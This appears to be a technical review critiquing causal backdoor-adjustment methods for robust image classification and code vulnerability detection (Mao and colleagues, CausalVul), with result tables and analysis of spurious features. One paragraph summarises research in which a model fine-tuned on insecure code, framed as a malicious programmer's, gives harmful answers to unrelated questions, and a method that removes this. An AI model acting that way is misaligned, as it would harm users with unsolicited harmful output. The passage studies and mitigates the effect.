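Selective prediction is the assumption that most needs checking, because it concerns what a trained network does. Mao and colleagues try to design their model so that it holds. The representation r comes from a pre-trained network or from a variational auto-encoder (VAE), which compresses images and learns to reconstruct them. They feed in the second image as small patches, which destroys its overall shape but keeps colours and textures. They also use a small prediction network, and argue that once it has obtained the spurious factors from the patches, it gains nothing by learning them again from r.

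By that argument, the network gains nothing by either using or avoiding the spurious factors in r. A VAE's representation must contain the background colour for the VAE to reconstruct the image, and the ordinary classification loss that Mao and colleagues use does not penalise a network for using that colour.

The formula also has a problem with overlap. It requires P(y | z, w') for combinations of z and w' from different images. Mao and colleagues describe Z as a direct function of W. If this is literally true, each w' can occur with only one z, and most of these combinations are impossible. The formula makes sense only if something besides W also affects Z.

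Training has a similar gap. The published algorithm pairs each representation with a random image of the same category, although another passage in the paper describes drawing both from the same image. Either way, training never pairs a waterbird's representation with a picture of a landbird. At test time, the second images come from all categories, so many of the averaged predictions are for pairs unlike any in training.

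The averaging may still work for a simpler reason. If each second image pushes the prediction towards its own category, these pushes largely cancel over a varied set of images, leaving a prediction that depends on r. This fits Mao and colleagues' finding that accuracy improves markedly once the number of second images exceeds the number of categories. They used 256 second images and ten samples of r, so a single classification averages 2,560 predictions.

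### How much of the gain comes from averaging

Two of their test datasets have a known spurious feature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The out-of-distribution score is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

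The coloured digits come from Mao, Cha and colleagues. In the training data, each handwritten digit from 0 to 9 has two background colours of its own. In the out-of-distribution test, the colours no longer indicate the digit.

Mao, Xia and colleagues also ran their new network with a single forward pass, without the averaging. The last two columns of the table split the change in accuracy, in percentage points, into the part due to the network alone and the part due to averaging.

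| Test | Ordinary training | New network, single pass | New network, averaging | Change before averaging | Change from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, out-of-distribution | 52.0% | 71.6% | 77.9% | +19.6 | +6.3 |
| Waterbirds, in-distribution | 97.3% | 96.8% | 96.8% | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Coloured digits, out-of-distribution | 8.3% | 38.8% | 51.4% | +30.5 | +12.6 |
| Coloured digits, in-distribution | 99.5% | 97.4% | 82.9% | −2.1 | −14.5 |

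The theorem justifies the averaging step, which accounts for 24% of the out-of-distribution gain on Waterbirds and 29% on the coloured digits. The rest of the gain appears before averaging and is hard to attribute to any one cause, because the new network differs from ordinary training in several ways. On the digits, for example, it has a second input and works from a VAE's representation. The scores for ordinary training match those that Mao, Cha and colleagues had published for a classifier trained on the original coloured images.

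On the digits, averaging also causes most of the drop in performance on familiar data. Removing a useful clue should cause some drop, but averaging over many random images should not do worse than using one of them. The size of the drop therefore suggests that the single pass used the test image itself as the second input. If so, the network could read the colour directly from the patches in the single pass, and averaging prevented this.

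The digits also provide a check on selective prediction. Accuracy is 82.9% with familiar colours and 51.4% with the others. If the estimate depended only on the digit's shape, the two accuracies would be about the same, so colour still affects the predictions, presumably through r.

The evidence for averaging is more consistent on larger datasets. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Mao and colleagues tested three representations from contrastive learning, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same image. The single pass scored 2.5 to 4.3 points below ordinary training. Averaging then added 4.6 to 5.2 points, for a net gain of 1.0 to 2.1 points over ordinary training. ImageNet-Rendition, which contains art and cartoons, showed the same pattern, with net gains of 0.4 to 1.8 points.

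With three representations from supervised training, most of the gain again came from the new network before averaging. On ImageNet-Sketch, the network added 4.7 to 6.1 points in a single pass, and averaging added another 2.3 to 3.4 points. Averaging improved accuracy in all twelve comparisons on these two datasets and in three more comparisons on photographs with misleading backgrounds.

Part of this improvement may come only from averaging away the disturbance that adding a second image can cause in predictions, so the small net gains are the best measure of the contrastive results. Mao and colleagues also had no separate validation data for the drawings and renditions, and reported the best score on the evaluation data itself. That tends to inflate results, and the inflation could account for much of a net gain of one or two points.

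### Why ordinary training fails on Waterbirds

Mao and colleagues compare their 77.9% on Waterbirds with 76.9% for group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that trains a network to do well on its worst group. But Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% with standard settings. Their main finding was that group DRO needs stronger regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. With stronger regularisation, group DRO reached 84.6%, and 91.4% after a wider search over settings. Showing the network all four groups equally often gave 88.0%. An advantage of the causal method is that it doesn't need to know the background of every training picture, as group DRO does.

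Their figure for ordinary training was also higher, at 60.0% with standard settings and 63.7% after the search. The causal method's total gain would be about 18 points over the first figure or 14 over the second, instead of 26.

The same experiments suggest that ordinary training fails on Waterbirds for a different reason than the theory gives. In the theory, P(Y | X) changes between domains, but the label in Waterbirds depends on the bird, so a picture that clearly shows a waterbird on land has the same correct label in training and in testing. The test only gives more weight to this rare combination. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network classified 100% of the training pictures correctly in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60.0% of new pictures from its worst group. It had fitted the rare examples without learning a rule that worked on similar pictures. The causal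 method may help with this problem too, but the propositions about changing domains do not explain why it would.

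## What counts as a confounder in code, and whether it can be observed

Mao and colleagues assumed that every image has causal and spurious factors, and relied on a network to separate them. In CausalVul, Rahman and colleagues apply the same algorithm to source code but specify in advance that the spurious factors are variable names and API calls. One can therefore check their causal graph against how people write and label code.

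### CausalVul's graph and equation

The graph has six variables. X is a function and Y is its label. M1 stands for variable names and M2 for API names. U stands for factors that the dataset does not record, such as the developers' expertise or the type of application. E is the environment, which is 0 for the training data and 1 for the code that the model meets later. Read in the way that best fits their argument, the arrows are

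E → U, U → M1, U → M2, M1 → X, M2 → X, U → Y, X → Y

A new environment brings different developers and applications. These favour different names and calls, and may also produce more or fewer vulnerabilities.

Two backdoor paths lead from X to Y: X ← M1 ← U → Y and X ← M2 ← U → Y. Conditioning on names and API calls blocks both, so nobody needs to know how senior the developers were. Adjusting for weight in the earlier medical example worked the same way. Rahman and colleagues arrive at their equation (1):

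P(Y | do(X=x)) = Σ_m1,m2 P(Y | X=x, m1, m2) P(m1) P(m2)

Multiplying P(m1) by P(m2) is correct only if names and API calls are independent, but in this graph both depend on U. In the worked example, junior developers use `myvar` in 80% of their functions and senior developers in 20%. Suppose the same percentages hold for `strcpy`, a C call that copies text without checking its length. Each then appears in half of all functions, so the product gives 25% for the pair. If the two are independent within each group of developers, the true share is 34%.

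The slip probably does little harm, because Rahman and colleagues write the joint probability P(M1, M2) a few lines later and their algorithm samples whole functions from the training set, where names and calls occur in realistic combinations. A bigger problem is that the algorithm uses the training set to represent the whole population. About half of the functions in Devign are vulnerable, probably a far larger share than in ordinary software, so names that are associated with vulnerable code get too much weight in the average.

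### Which way the arrows point

The CausalVul paper is inconsistent about the arrows between X and the two spurious features. It says that names and API calls "influence the code", which implies arrows into X, but then adds "the edges X to M1 and M2". The backdoor criterion excludes descendants of X, so equation (1) would not follow if names descended from the code. The second phrase is probably a slip, because the rest of the argument works only if names and calls lie between U and X.

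Neither direction describes code very well. A variable name is part of the function's text, so it is neither a cause nor an effect of that text. Imgrund, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *Broken Promises*, avoid this difficulty by splitting the code X into a causal part C and artifacts A, such as layout and names. In their graph, both parts feed the model's representation R, which determines the prediction Y:

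X → C, X → A, C → R, A → R, R → Y

They then intervene on C instead of on the whole function:

P(Y | do(C)) = Σ_a P(Y | C, a) P(a)

Here A descends from X but not from C, and conditioning on A blocks the only backdoor path, C ← X → A → R → Y. So adjusting for names can be valid even if they come from the code, as long as the intervention is on the part that contains the flaw. Imgrund and colleagues use the formula to evaluate detectors they have already trained.

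The arrow from U to Y in CausalVul's graph is harder to defend. Rahman and colleagues justify it by saying that junior developers may introduce more vulnerabilities. But a junior developer makes a function vulnerable by writing it badly, and that effect passes through X. If the text of a function determined whether it was vulnerable, U would have no separate influence on the label, so there would be no confounding to remove and P(Y | X) would equal P(Y | do(X)). A model could still rely on names, but only because it had learned P(Y | X) poorly from limited data, as the ordinary network did on Waterbirds.

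The arrow makes sense if something outside the function affects the label. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) argues that this is the normal case, because nobody can tell whether most functions contain a vulnerability without further context. A function that copies data without checking its length, for example, may be safe if every caller checks first. This context can differ between applications, so it belongs in U. Including it justifies the arrow, but it also means the detector's input lacks information it needs, and adjusting for names cannot supply it.

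With the arrow in place, the causal effect is no longer the same in every environment. Rahman and colleagues say that after the intervention, the relation between X and Y does not depend on E. In their graph, however, E still reaches Y through U:

P(Y | do(x)) = Σ_u P(Y | x, u) P(u | E)

Mao and colleagues avoided this by assuming that a new domain changes only how images arise. In CausalVul's graph, a different mix of junior and senior developers can change the effect, as it did in the `myvar` example. However, such a shift may raise or lower every function's probability by a similar amount. If so, a new threshold for flagging functions would correct most of it, and the adjustment would still handle changes in naming habits.

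### Paths that names and API calls leave open

If U affects the code only through names and API calls, these two backdoor paths are the only ones. But expertise also affects how a developer checks for errors or divides up a task. If such habits influence X directly, the path X ← U → Y stays open no matter how we handle names.

Imgrund and colleagues list coding style, control flow (the order in which a program runs its statements) and naming as features that can vary between projects and so become spurious. They add that the full list could be infinitely long. Rahman and colleagues say that others could extend their graph with more spurious features, and leave this to future work. Mao and colleagues consider it "overly stringent" to assume that one can observe every backdoor variable in most image datasets, so they looked for a method that does not need this assumption.

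Layout is an example of a feature that the graph omits. Imgrund and colleagues trained several detectors on Big-Vul and then altered the test functions. Reformatting a function with a standard tool changes its spacing and line breaks but none of its names. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on vulnerable functions and accuracy on safe ones, so guessing scores 50%. CodeT5+, like LineVul, reads code as text, while ReVeal uses a graph.

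| Version of the test code | CodeT5+ | LineVul | ReVeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.6% | 93.1% | 63.6% |
| Reformatted in one of four common styles | 59.0–59.2% | 57.7–59.0% | 63.4–63.6% |
| Reformatted, random variable names, no comments | 50.7% | 50.4% | 62.3% |

Reformatting alone lowered CodeT5+'s score by about 35 points. Randomizing names and removing comments lowered it by roughly another 8. All four styles had nearly the same effect, so it is more likely that any reformatting erased a clue to the label in the original layout than that the models were reacting to one unfamiliar style.

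This clue may exist in only one version of the data. A balanced accuracy of about 94% on Rahman and colleagues' version of Big-Vul would imply an F1 above 0.5, but their baseline models scored below 0.4, so those models cannot have had the same advantage. Even so, an adjustment for names and API calls would not have been designed to catch a clue this large.

A function from PHP's source code shows a smaller clue of the same kind. The function is vulnerable because it converts a value to a number without checking the value's type. LineVul flagged it correctly, but its attention was highest on a harmless line that sets up a matrix, and within that line on the tokens `float`, `{{` and `}}`. Imgrund and colleagues found these tokens together in 198 vulnerable training functions and 67 non-vulnerable ones, although the dataset has about 13 times as many non-vulnerable functions. After they changed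 the layout and wrote some of the numbers differently, LineVul classified the function as non-vulnerable. None of these tokens is a variable name or an API call, though high attention does not prove that a token decided the prediction.

CausalVul's algorithm may adjust for more than its graph does. Rahman and colleagues compute M by passing another function's whole text, not just its names, through the first four of the encoder's twelve layers, so M can also carry information about keywords, brackets and comments. M is therefore closer to the low-level signals in Mao and colleagues' images, and it may block some of the remaining paths. But M can then also contain causal features, such as a missing check, and the averaging would weaken those as well.

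### Combining a function with another function's names

Equation (1) requires P(Y | X=x, m1, m2) for every set of names and calls in the population. But x is the text of a function, which already includes its names and calls. A function with the exact text of `av_fft_init` uses `nbits`, so it cannot use `dst0` in its place. Because other combinations are impossible, overlap fails, and the only defined term of the sum is the one with the function's own names and calls.

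Researchers who adjust for natural-language text have the same difficulty. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) considers the effect of a linguistic property, such as politeness. The text determines whether the property is present, so adjusting for the whole text breaks overlap, because the property's probability given that text is always 0 or 1. Long texts are a problem even when they do not determine the treatment, because strict overlap becomes harder to satisfy as the number of variables grows. *Text and Causal Inference* (2020), a review, cites this result from D'Amour and colleagues.

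One remedy is to adjust for only part of the text. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) assumes that only some words in a text affect both the treatment and the outcome. Overlap can hold for those words even when it fails in practice for the full text, so the paper proposes a method that learns to select a small set of relevant words.

When a dataset lacks some combinations of variable names and functions, a refactoring tool can produce them, which is a better remedy than ordinary prose offers. Let X stand for what the function does, with a placeholder for each name. Any set of names can then go with any function, provided that the names don't clash. Imgrund and colleagues do something similar when they rewrite each test function in several versions and average the predictions, so each prediction in the average is about code that exists.

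CausalVul instead replaces x with its representation R and combines R with features from other functions. The encoder computes R from code that includes the original names, and Rahman and colleagues assume that R contains both causal and spurious features. When they pair the R of `av_fft_init` with features of a function that uses other names, the result still does not correspond to any real function, so the theory gives no reason to trust the network's prediction.

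API calls are harder than names to separate from the rest of the function. Adding a call in code that never runs, as PerturbAPI does, leaves the function's behaviour unchanged, but removing or replacing a call that does run usually changes it. So editing cannot restore overlap for many combinations of behaviour and API calls.

### API calls that belong to the flaw

An API call can also be part of what makes a function vulnerable. Das and colleagues sort code features into vulnerability features and spurious ones. They treat identifier names as spurious, but they count "sensitive API calls", which are calls to system functions known for causing vulnerabilities, as vulnerability features. Rahman and colleagues' own example fits this, since they blame the flaw in `av_fft_init` on the misuse of `av_freep`. They also justify the arrow from U to Y by saying that certain APIs may be more likely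 to introduce vulnerabilities, and they mention SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query.

Their method chooses spurious calls by how often each occurs in the two classes, which cannot resolve this. A call such as `strcpy` could be more common in vulnerable functions because it is dangerous.

The best defence of CausalVul rests on the difference between the presence of a call and its use. Many safe functions call `av_freep`, and a function becomes vulnerable only if it makes the call at the wrong time or not at all. A model should therefore ignore how often a call appears in vulnerable code and look at how the function uses it. This defence works if R encodes the use and M encodes only the presence. The training procedure doesn't guarantee this, since both come from the same encoder and R also encodes which calls are present.

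Imgrund and colleagues write that developers usually choose variable names deliberately, so random renaming removes some causal information along with the artifacts. Strictly, a name does not cause a flaw, but it can be evidence of one. For example, the parameter name `untrusted_len` indicates that a caller may pass in a hostile value, which may not be clear from the rest of the function. If most functions cannot be classified without context, such names may be among the best clues a detector has, and a model that ignores all names would lose them.

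### Why a wrong graph might still produce a better model

CausalVul could improve a detector even if equation (1) does not estimate a causal effect. Mixing in features from a second function may act as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting incidental details of its training data. Averaging several predictions can also cancel some of their errors.

This second effect may appear in Imgrund and colleagues' results. Reformatting barely affected ReVeal and another detector, StackLSTM, so they had little layout bias to remove. Yet averaging each detector's predictions over the altered versions of a function raised balanced accuracy to 64.2% for ReVeal and 64.8% for StackLSTM, which is 0.6 and 1.9 points above their respective best scores on any single version.

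Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they are not sure whether R contains the causal features, and point to the improved results instead. That is a reasonable defence of a practical tool, but the improvements don't support the graph, because regularisation would produce them too. Whether the improvements come from a correct graph or from regularisation matters when the model is used on new code. We could use a correct graph to work out which changes in the environment the model can withstand, whereas regularisation may help with some changes and not others, and we would have to test the model to find out which.

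### Projects, labels and duplicates

Some confounders in vulnerability data are easier to observe than a developer's skill, most clearly the project a function comes from. Imgrund and colleagues point out that many projects format their code automatically, so each has a recognisable style. If one project contributes more vulnerable functions than another, its style will correlate with the label.

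A dataset built from public repositories can easily record which project each sample came from. The version history also gives the author and date of each commit, which could be used to estimate a developer's experience. U is therefore hidden partly because the datasets omit this information. But adjusting for the project would create an overlap problem, since a function that uses FFmpeg's internal data types is very unlikely to occur in QEMU. It also would not give the model the rate of vulnerabilities in a project it has never seen.

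Labelling errors can also create spurious correlations. Because Devign's labels come from whole commits, a function that a security fix only tidied is still labelled vulnerable. A project whose developers make large commits will have more of these false labels, so the names common in its code will correlate with "vulnerable" even if the code is no worse. Adjustment might remove that correlation but would not correct the labels. Y is the label in the dataset, so even a perfect estimate of P(Y | do(X)) would reproduce systematic labelling errors.

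Duplicated functions are a different problem. If copies of a function appear in both the training and test sets, a model can identify the function by its names and output the memorised label. This is data leakage, and the remedy is to remove the copies. Until then, relying on names raises test scores, so any method that reduces that reliance looks worse.

*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* tests how well a model can predict the label without seeing the structure of the code. A simple classifier, built from many small decision trees, received only the number of times each word occurs in a function. It reached an F1 of 0.62 on Devign, which is no better than flagging every function. On Big-Vul it reached 0.86, which is far better than flagging every function, so the word counts in that dataset must be very informative.

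Word counts give some real evidence of flaws, since they include dangerous calls. But they cannot show whether a program uses memory before or after freeing it, so real flaws are unlikely to explain a score of 0.86. On a third dataset, DiverseVul, the same classifier fell well short of the best detectors. The paper suggests that DiverseVul may contain fewer spurious features.

### Finding candidates without guessing

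Rahman and colleagues guessed from experience which features were spurious, then tested the guesses with perturbations. Das and colleagues had a better guide for identifying real flaws, because SARD's comments describe them. They read the comments and sorted them into categories, which they discussed until they all agreed. No dataset marks the features that a model should ignore, so for those they relied on earlier studies and on assumptions built into existing detectors. Both approaches miss any spurious feature that nobody thinks to look for.

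Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for English text. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each as a short program that returns true or false for any text.
2. A statistical test keeps the patterns that correlate with a label, and repeats the check on data held back for this purpose.
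3. A screening step keeps the patterns that seem to mislead the trained classifier, which are those where it predicts the associated label too often when that label is wrong.
4. Another language model edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning, and the method measures how far the classifier's prediction moves.

They tested it on BERT and RoBERTa, encoders of the same family as CodeBERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Of ten patterns that correlated with a label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. In one of the patterns, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". The odds of a contradiction were ten times the usual for such pairs, yet neither model relied on the pattern. A strong correlation in the data is therefore not enough to show that a model uses a feature.

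The results for film reviews are relevant to the problem with API calls. Patterns such as words of praise correlated strongly with the label, but removing them while keeping the sentiment had almost no effect, and the method confirmed none of the thirteen patterns it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the label measures. A call that misuses memory is related to the label "vulnerable" in a similar way. Removing the call while leaving the flaw in place would be a fairer test than counting how often the call appears in each class. The film-review evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from a single training run of one model.

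The same method could be used on code to propose patterns in layout, function length or the order of statements. Step 4 might be more reliable for some code edits, because a refactoring tool can rename a variable without changing the program's behaviour, whereas edits to English text need a judge. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label. The method would still miss anything that a short program cannot detect in the input. Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style bias as examples, and a developer's seniority would be another. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, so the measured effect may overstate how much the model relies on that pattern.

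Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, search the model's weights instead of its input. They treat how people built a dataset as the confounder. In one of their cases, a model that learns to write insecure code then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier researchers had produced the training examples by prompting for code with hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer. The prompt determined both the task and the malicious persona, so the model learned them together. When the researchers framed the same code as educational, the harmful answers did not appear.

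The method relies on the persona pushing the weights in the same direction on every fine-tuning example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. The largest single direction in the total weight change will then be close to the persona's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues proved this for cases where the persona's push is much stronger than the task's. They then repeated the fine-tuning and blocked any change along that direction. On a coding model with 32 billion parameters, this removed all the misalignment they measured and kept 98% of the task performance.

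A vulnerability detector probably does not meet these conditions. A name like `myvar` occurs in only some functions, so it does not push the weights on every example. The largest direction in a detector might be the difference between "vulnerable" and "not vulnerable", and blocking it would remove what the model is supposed to learn. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that a person inspect the direction and use knowledge of the subject to judge whether it is spurious, so their method only narrows down the candidates.

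## Backdoor adjustment in vulnerability detection: the CausalVul experiments

CausalVul changes how a detector learns and makes predictions so that an existing encoder depends less on variable names and API calls. Rahman and colleagues applied it to CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder, and compared each with its baseline.

### Training on pairs of functions

An ordinary detector learns from one function at a time, whereas CausalVul learns from pairs. For each training function x with label y, a training step goes as follows:

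1. The encoder reads x, and its last layer produces the representation r.
2. The procedure picks a second function x' with the same label as x. In most versions, x' also shares spurious names or calls with x.
3. The first four of the encoder's twelve layers read x' and produce a second vector, M.
4. A small two-layer network receives r and M joined end to end, and predicts a label.
5. The training algorithm compares the prediction with y and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

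Rahman and colleagues take M from the early layers because those layers tend to encode low-level features, and they expect spurious features to be low-level. The two functions share misleading names, but their labels have different root causes. The researchers hope the network will learn to get the names from M and the root cause from r. Replacing M with vectors from other functions would then remove the influence of the names.

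The training objective does not enforce this division of roles, since r also contains the names. Because x' always has the same label as x, any evidence in M about the label of x' is also evidence about the label of x. The network can therefore reduce its training error by classifying x' and relying less on x.

Rahman and colleagues tried six ways of obtaining x'. In all of them, x' has the same label as x, and the user sets the number k.

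| Setting | How the procedure obtains x' |
|---|---|
| Var1 | Pick the function that shares the most spurious variable names with x |
| Var2 | Pick a function at random and replace up to k of its variable names with names from x |
| API1 | Pick the function that shares the most spurious API calls with x |
| API2 | Pick a function at random and insert k API calls from x as dead code |
| API3 | Pick a function at random and insert k calls as dead code, chosen from the most frequent 10% of spurious API calls |
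| Var+API | Pick a function as in Var1, then insert dead code as in API3 |

They also tried the API3 approach with variable names, but it did not work well. Var+API was the best of the combinations they tested.

API3 does not fit the method's rationale, because x' need not share any calls with x. Spurious calls are those associated with one label, so inserting them presumably makes the label of x' more obvious. Yet API3 gave some of the best results on Devign, which suggests that shared features matter less than the rationale implies.

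### Averaging over 40 other functions

To classify a new function, CausalVul computes the function's r once and draws K = 40 functions at random from the training set. These can have either label and need not share any names with the new function. The network makes one prediction for each drawn function's M vector, and the average of the 40 predictions determines the label. This adds little computation, because one can compute M for every training function in advance.

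This example of a single prediction uses invented numbers. Half of the training functions are vulnerable. The name `myvar` appears in 75% of the vulnerable functions and 25% of the safe ones, and M records only whether a function contains it. Based on r alone, the new function has an estimated 60% probability of being vulnerable. Suppose that 20 of the 40 drawn functions contain `myvar`, which is the average number.

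| Drawn functions | Number | Probability predicted from r and M |
|---|---|---|
| With `myvar` | 20 | 0.82 |
| Without `myvar` | 20 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 40 | | 0.58 |

The average is above 0.5, so the answer is "vulnerable". The number of draws that contain `myvar` typically varies by about three, which moves the average by about 0.04. A borderline function can therefore get different answers on different runs.

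The two probabilities come from Bayes' rule. Suppose that x' is simply a random function with the same label as x, so that M carries information about x only through that label. The best possible network then multiplies the odds, where odds are p / (1 − p):

odds(vulnerable | r, M) = odds(vulnerable | r) × P(M | vulnerable) / P(M | safe)

Here r alone gives odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Drawing a function with `myvar` multiplies these odds by 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which gives 4.5, or a probability of 0.82. Drawing one without it divides them by 3, which gives 0.5, or a probability of 0.33.

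With this rule, averaging cancels the influence of names in the drawn functions, but it cannot remove a bias that is already in r, such as the influence of misleading names in the new function. Suppose someone renames the variables in the new function, and the probability from r alone drops from 0.60 to 0.30. The average then drops from 0.58 to 0.34, and the answer changes to "safe".

More generally, higher odds from r always give a higher average over the same draws. Averaging therefore doesn't change how functions rank from most to least suspicious. It can only change which ones score above 0.5. With many draws, it pulls each probability towards the share of vulnerable functions in the training set, which makes little difference on a balanced dataset. If only 5.78% of the training functions were vulnerable, as in Big-Vul, about 11 of the 40 draws would contain `myvar`. A function with a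 probability of 0.60 from r would then average 0.47, and the detector would classify it as safe.

This analysis describes an ideal network in a simplified case. API3 comes close to that case, since its x' is random apart from the label and the inserted calls. In the other settings, x' also shares names or calls with x, so the network could learn to read them from M, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

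### The score for flagging everything

A detector that flags every function as vulnerable gets an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of functions that are vulnerable. On Big-Vul, that F1 is 0.11. On Devign, where Rahman and colleagues report that 53.22% of functions are vulnerable, it would be 0.69, which is higher than every Devign score in their paper.

Other counts are closer to the 45% in the original Devign paper. Coimbra, Reis and colleagues (2021), in *On using distributed representations of source code*, list 1,255 of 2,732 functions (45.9%) as vulnerable in the Devign test set from *CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of benchmark tasks for code models. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) gives 45.6% for the whole dataset, and *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) gives 54% non-vulnerable, or 46%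 vulnerable. The correct F1 score for flagging every function in Devign is therefore 0.63.

These comparisons assume that Rahman and colleagues computed F1 for the vulnerable class, though they do not say so. Their Big-Vul scores of about 0.4 fit this assumption, because if they had averaged the F1 of the two classes, a program that labeled every function safe would score 0.49.

Flagging every function in Devign as vulnerable gives an F1 of about 0.63, but a detector that scores lower can still be useful. Coimbra and colleagues trained Code2vec, a small network that takes paths through a program's syntax tree as input. Its F1 was 0.60, yet it classified 61.4% of the test functions correctly, compared with 45.9% for flagging everything. A gain of a few hundredths in F1 on Devign may therefore mean only that a detector flags more functions. Rahman and colleagues report only F1, so their results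 don't show whether their detectors do this.

### Results on ordinary test data

The first experiment used the original test functions, without perturbations. The table gives F1, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Encoder and dataset | Baseline | Var1 | Var2 | API1 | API2 | API3 | Var+API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, Devign | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
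| GraphCodeBERT, Devign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| UniXcoder, Devign | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| CodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| UniXcoder, Big-Vul | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

CausalVul beats the baseline in 30 of the 36 comparisons, ties in five and loses in one (GraphCodeBERT with API1 on Devign), although Rahman and colleagues write that it wins for all settings, datasets and models. The largest gain is 0.05 and the average is just under 0.02. They also report the summary percentages inconsistently, giving gains of 6% on Big-Vul and 7% on Devign in the introduction but 7% on Big-Vul and 6% on Devign in the results section.

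An average gain of 0.02 is hard to distinguish from variation between training runs. When Rahman and colleagues tested the baselines for their perturbation study, CodeBERT scored 0.36 on the unmodified Big-Vul test set, compared with 0.38 in this experiment. Four of the other five baseline scores also differ, each by 0.01. Most of the 36 comparisons show a gain, but they share only six baselines, so one baseline that scored low by chance can produce six apparent gains.

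The improvement for CodeBERT on Devign is more convincing. The baseline was 0.61 both times, and all six settings beat it by at least 0.02. UniXcoder with API3 also does more than label every function vulnerable. That would give a precision of 46%, while an F1 of 0.68 requires at least about 52%, even with perfect recall.

If CausalVul worked as the theory describes, these scores should not have risen. *CodeXGLUE* shuffled the functions at random before splitting them, so the training and test sets come from the same two projects and share naming habits. A detector that stops using useful correlations should lose some accuracy here, as Mao and colleagues' image classifier did on familiar pictures. Rahman and colleagues were surprised by the rise and suggest that CausalVul learns enough additional causal signals to make up for the loss. Regularisation, the additional layers or a tendency to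 flag more functions could also explain the rise.

*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) had already reported a higher F1 on Big-Vul, 0.91, using a fine-tuned CodeBERT and the same data split that Rahman and colleagues later used. Rahman and colleagues also believe that their results are the best reported on the two datasets, which is incorrect for Big-Vul.

Much of that 0.91 seems to come from whitespace, the kind of layout clue that Imgrund and colleagues found in Big-Vul. Yin, Ni and Wang (2024) reproduced the result at 0.90 in *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability*. When they trimmed the spaces at the start and end of each line and retrained the model, they got 0.40. The same change lowered UniXcoder's F1 from 0.86 to 0.26. Removing blank lines and comments made little difference to either model.

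CausalVul's CodeBERT baseline of 0.38 is close to the trimmed LineVul's score. Rahman and colleagues state in a footnote that they did not normalise the code, but their processing may have removed the indentation anyway. If so, their scores are a more realistic measure of vulnerability detection than 0.91. But CausalVul's best CodeBERT score of 0.41 is still only 0.01 above the score Yin and colleagues obtained without a causal step.

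### Results on perturbed code

The second experiment used the versions of the misleading variable names and API calls that had lowered each baseline's performance most in the perturbation study. Rahman and colleagues tested each setting only against the matching perturbation, so the results do not show, for example, whether a detector trained with API3 also resists misleading variable names.

| Perturbation and setting | CodeBERT, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, Devign | UniXcoder, Devign | CodeBERT, Big-Vul | GraphCodeBERT, Big-Vul | UniXcoder, Big-Vul |
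|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: baseline | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Names: Var1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Names: Var2 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| API calls: baseline | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| API calls: API1 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| API calls: API2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| API calls: API3 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
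| Both: baseline | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Both: Var+API | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

CausalVul beats the baseline in 29 of these 36 comparisons, ties in five and loses in two. In the two losses, GraphCodeBERT's F1 on Devign with misleading API calls falls sharply, from 0.47 to 0.35 with API1 and to 0.39 with API2. Rahman and colleagues write in the abstract of their paper for the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering that CausalVul "consistently improved" accuracy, robustness and performance on new data for every model and dataset. On perturbed code, that is true only if one picks the best setting for each model after seeing the results.

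The largest gain is on Devign with misleading API calls, where API3 raises UniXcoder's F1 from 0.35 to 0.57. The claimed 62% improvement comes from this result. The claimed 100% improvement on Big-Vul comes from UniXcoder's F1 rising from 0.05 to 0.10 with both perturbations. An F1 of 0.10 is still slightly below the score for flagging everything as vulnerable.

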